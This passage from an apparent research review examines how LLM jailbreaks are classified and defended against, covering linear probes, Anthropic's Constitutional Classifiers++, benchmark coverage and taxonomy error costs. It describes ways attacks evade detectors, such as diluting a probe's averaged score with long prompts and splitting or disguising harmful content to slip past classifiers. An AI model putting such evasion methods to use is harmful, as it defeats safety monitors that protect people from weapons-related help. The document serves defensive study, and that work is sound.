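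Their main difficulty was that probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones. One cause is that averaging scores over a long prompt can hide the harmful tokens. Suppose, for example, that a probe scores each token and flags the prompt if the average is above zero. If a prompt has 100 harmful tokens that score 5 and 100 ordinary tokens that score −1, its average is (500 − 100) / 200 = 2, and the probe flags it. If the same 100 harmful tokens appear among 9,900 ordinary ones, the average is (500 − 9,900) / 10,000 = −0.94, and the probe misses them.

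The harmful tokens' scores have not changed, so the failure comes from how the probe combines them. Taking the highest score instead of the average gives 5 in both cases. Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe uses this idea, with several learned scores per token, and did better on long inputs than probes that average. A developer could easily have mistaken the original failure for evidence that long prompts work through a different mechanism. When a detector fails on a new kind of input, researchers need to rule out a fault in the detector before putting the input in a new class.

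Kramár and colleagues found that broad generalisation required varied training data as well as the right choice of probe. They say their work does not fully solve the problem of jailbreaks or multi-turn conversations. The results agree with Kirch and colleagues' finding that probes often fail on an attack left out of training.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every exchange (the user's request and the model's answer so far). If the probe flags an exchange, the system passes it to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier model. A false alarm from the first probe therefore uses some extra computation but doesn't immediately lead to a refusal.

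In a shadow deployment, where the system ran on real traffic without affecting users, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an earlier generation of the classifiers. People paid to break the system spent over 1,700 hours trying, and none found a universal jailbreak, defined here as one method that gets answers to all eight target questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

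Kramár and colleagues also combined their probe with a larger language model, which they consulted only when the probe's result was uncertain. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either alone, although the error bars were wide. Both laboratories thus treat the probe as a filter that takes little compute and whose mistakes another system can correct. Attackers can adapt to internal monitors as well as to refusal training, so a probe may be less accurate on future attacks than on past ones.

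These systems work without any theory of how jailbreaks fall into classes. Their developers trained the probes to recognise harmful requests or exchanges, and they may detect the harm whichever technique the attacker used. The red-teaming result is for Anthropic's whole system, so it can't show how far the probe alone would generalise. The probes' practical usefulness is therefore weak evidence that the jailbreaks they catch share a mechanism.

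### When a new technique is only a new instance

Suppose someone reports a new jailbreak technique. Researchers run it on a model, find that it lowers the refusal signal but leaves the harm signal in place, and conclude that it is a known failure in a new form.

A conclusion of this kind is almost unavoidable with only two signals, because every successful jailbreak must fall into one of the four classes. Even an attack that worked in an entirely new way would get one of the existing labels. The classification needs a way to identify attacks that don't fit. One option is to restore the suppressed signal and check whether refusal returns. If it doesn't, the attack must also be doing something else.

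On a rival account of novelty, based on the text of jailbreaks, most new attacks recombine a limited stock of skills, such as adopting a persona, disguising words, appealing to authority or splitting up a request. The strongest attack on GPT-4 in *Jailbroken*, for example, combined known techniques and did far better than they did separately. If this account is right, a developer could prepare for future attacks by training on many combinations of known skills, without looking inside the model.

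The skills account has a similar problem to the four classes. A list of 20 skills allows 1,350 descriptions that use one, two or three skills. If the skills are as broad as "reframes the request", researchers will find a description for nearly any attack. Describing a new attack in terms of old skills is therefore weak evidence for the account unless the description also predicts something, such as which defences the attack will get past.

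The two accounts can both be true, because one concerns what the attacker writes and the other concerns what that writing does to the model. But they lead to different choices about which attacks should share a defence. A multiple-choice question and an optimised suffix use very different skills, yet both can lower the refusal signal. Two persona prompts use the same skill but may affect different signals in different models. For pairs like these, researchers could train a defence on one attack and see which account better predicts whether the defence works on the other.

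In a fair test, researchers would also fix the list of skills and the internal classes using only attacks known before some date, then apply both to later attacks. If they adjusted either scheme after seeing the new attacks, they could always make it fit. For each scheme, they would record how many later attacks fit and whether fitting predicted how an attack fared against existing defences.

Anthropic's experience complicates both accounts. Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks that spread harmful information across harmless-looking text for the model to reassemble, and others that disguise the model's answer. Splitting and disguise were both familiar skills, but the attacks still got past the earlier generation of classifiers, which judged requests and answers separately.

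Anthropic responded by having one classifier read the request and the answer together. The rate of serious successful attacks fell by about half, from 0.0187 to 0.0089 per thousand attempts, although these figures come from only 13 and 2 such attacks. This fix did not depend on what the attacks did to the model's harm or refusal signals. Whether an attack is new depends partly on what the existing defence can examine, which a classification of prompts or activations would leave out.

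### Why covering every known class is not safety

Researchers build classes of jailbreaks from attacks that people have already found, so a model can withstand every known class and still be vulnerable to an attack outside those classes. Withstanding them all therefore doesn't show that the model is safe, whether the classes are based on internal mechanisms or prompt techniques.

Maple and colleagues state that they drew the MLCommons benchmark's attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and did not develop new ones. The benchmark implements twelve attacks and reports results for eleven. Each attack belongs to exactly one of the taxonomy's seventeen leaves, so the results cover at most eleven leaves, or about 65%. The benchmark includes at least one attack from each of the eight broader categories, even though it does not cover every leaf.

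Searching for new attacks helps, but the result depends on who searches. Cunningham and colleagues tested a two-stage version of their system before adding probes. Participants in the bounty programme found no single jailbreak that got the system to answer all the target questions. Expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. If Anthropic had relied only on the programme, it would have missed them.

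### Twelve techniques in two classes

A defence's coverage also depends on whether people count techniques or classes. Suppose researchers know twelve techniques and a defence stops nine of them. Measurements on one model show that eight of the twelve suppress refusal but leave the harm signal in place (class A), while the other four suppress the harm signal (class B). The defence stops all eight techniques in class A but only one in class B.

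| Way of counting | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Techniques stopped | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Classes with at least one technique stopped | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| Average of the two classes' rates | (100% + 25%) / 2 = 62.5% |
| Classes with every technique stopped | 1 of 2 (50%) |

All four figures are correct, but the count by technique is easy to inflate. If researchers split the persona attacks in class A into eight more named varieties, all of which the defence stops, coverage would rise to 17 of 20, or 85%, though the model would be no safer. If they split class B more finely instead, coverage would probably fall.

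The counts by class also mislead. Three of the twelve techniques still work, but "both classes covered" sounds as if none do, and "half the classes covered" could suggest that half do. None of the figures measures the risk from a determined attacker, who can try all twelve techniques and needs only one to succeed.

Broad classes can also make undiscovered attacks look less likely than they are. Statisticians have a rough way to estimate the chance that the next item in a random sample will belong to a type not seen before, known as the Good–Turing estimate:

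chance of an unseen type ≈ number of types seen exactly once / number of items seen

The estimate depends on how the techniques are classified. Suppose a finer classification puts the twelve techniques into six classes, three of which have only one member. The estimate is then 3/12, or 25%. With classes A and B, which each have more than one member, it is 0/12, or zero. Even 25% could be too low, because attackers don't pick techniques at random. Once a defence stops the familiar ones, they have a strong reason to look for others.

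### The costs of merging and splitting

When researchers group jailbreaks into classes, they can mistakenly merge attacks that work differently or split attacks that work the same way.

Wrongly merging attacks into one class leads to false confidence in a fix. A developer repairs the model against one attack, assumes the repair covers the rest of the class, and stops testing. HARC's average score carries a mild form of this risk, because anyone who grouped the four attacks together and looked only at the average would miss that CodeAttack's score had barely changed in the smaller models. The people harmed by such a mistake may have no part in the decision, and the developer may not learn of it until someone uses an attack the repair missed.

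Wrongly splitting one weakness into several groups mostly wastes effort. Two teams might build separate repairs for it, or a developer might train on several versions of an attack when one would have been enough. It also distorts the public record, because if every variation counts as a new failure, a model may appear to be getting worse when people are only dividing the same weakness into more categories. That can draw attention away from a more serious problem.

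A simple calculation shows how the balance affects the decision. Let p be the probability that two attacks really belong together, M the cost of merging them wrongly and S the cost of splitting them wrongly. Merging has the lower expected cost when

(1 − p) × M < p × S,  which means  p > M / (M + S)

If wrongly merging two jailbreaks does 20 times as much harm as wrongly splitting them, researchers should merge them only when the probability that they share a mechanism is above 20/21, or about 95%. If the two errors are equally harmful, any probability above 50% is enough. For a model that might help someone make a weapon, a wrong merge could be far worse than a wrong split, and little of the evidence for shared mechanisms supports 95% confidence. When a team is only deciding which attacks to study first, a wrong merge does little harm relative to a wrong split, so a provisional grouping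 is reasonable.

Developers can also lower M directly by testing a fix on every attack in the class. Trying a known prompt on a repaired model takes much less work than designing a separate repair. Developers would then use the internal class to choose which repair to try, and test it to see which attacks it worked against.

### Keeping prompt-level groups for reporting

For benchmarks and incident reports, grouping by prompt technique has an advantage over any internal criterion because anyone who has the prompt can do it. A user who reports a jailbreak of a closed model can say that it used role play or an encoding, but cannot measure a projection. Maple and colleagues designed their benchmark on this basis.

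Because the benchmark needs only a prompt and an answer, it can also test products that combine several models with filters and other controls. An internal class is hard to define for such a product. A filter may block a jailbreak before it reaches the main model, or the main model may comply and a second model withhold the answer, so the harm and refusal signals in any one model wouldn't explain what the whole system did.

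Comparisons between systems need stable categories too. In Chua and colleagues' measurements, persona framing falls in one internal class for Llama and seems to fall in another for Qwen. A benchmark organised by internal class would have to move the same prompt between rows depending on the model, so the scores in a row would come from different prompts for different models. With prompt categories, each row contains the same attacks for every model. Maple and colleagues could therefore report, for example, that role play and templates, along with wrappers and rigid formats, had the highest average success rates across the systems they tested.

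A developer cannot learn from a prompt category why an attack worked, but a report can include both a prompt label and an internal one. The prompt technique would come first, since it is available for every case. Anyone with access to the activations could add the internal class, the test used to assign it, and the exact model version. Later readers could then check whether the same repair worked against attacks with the same internal label.
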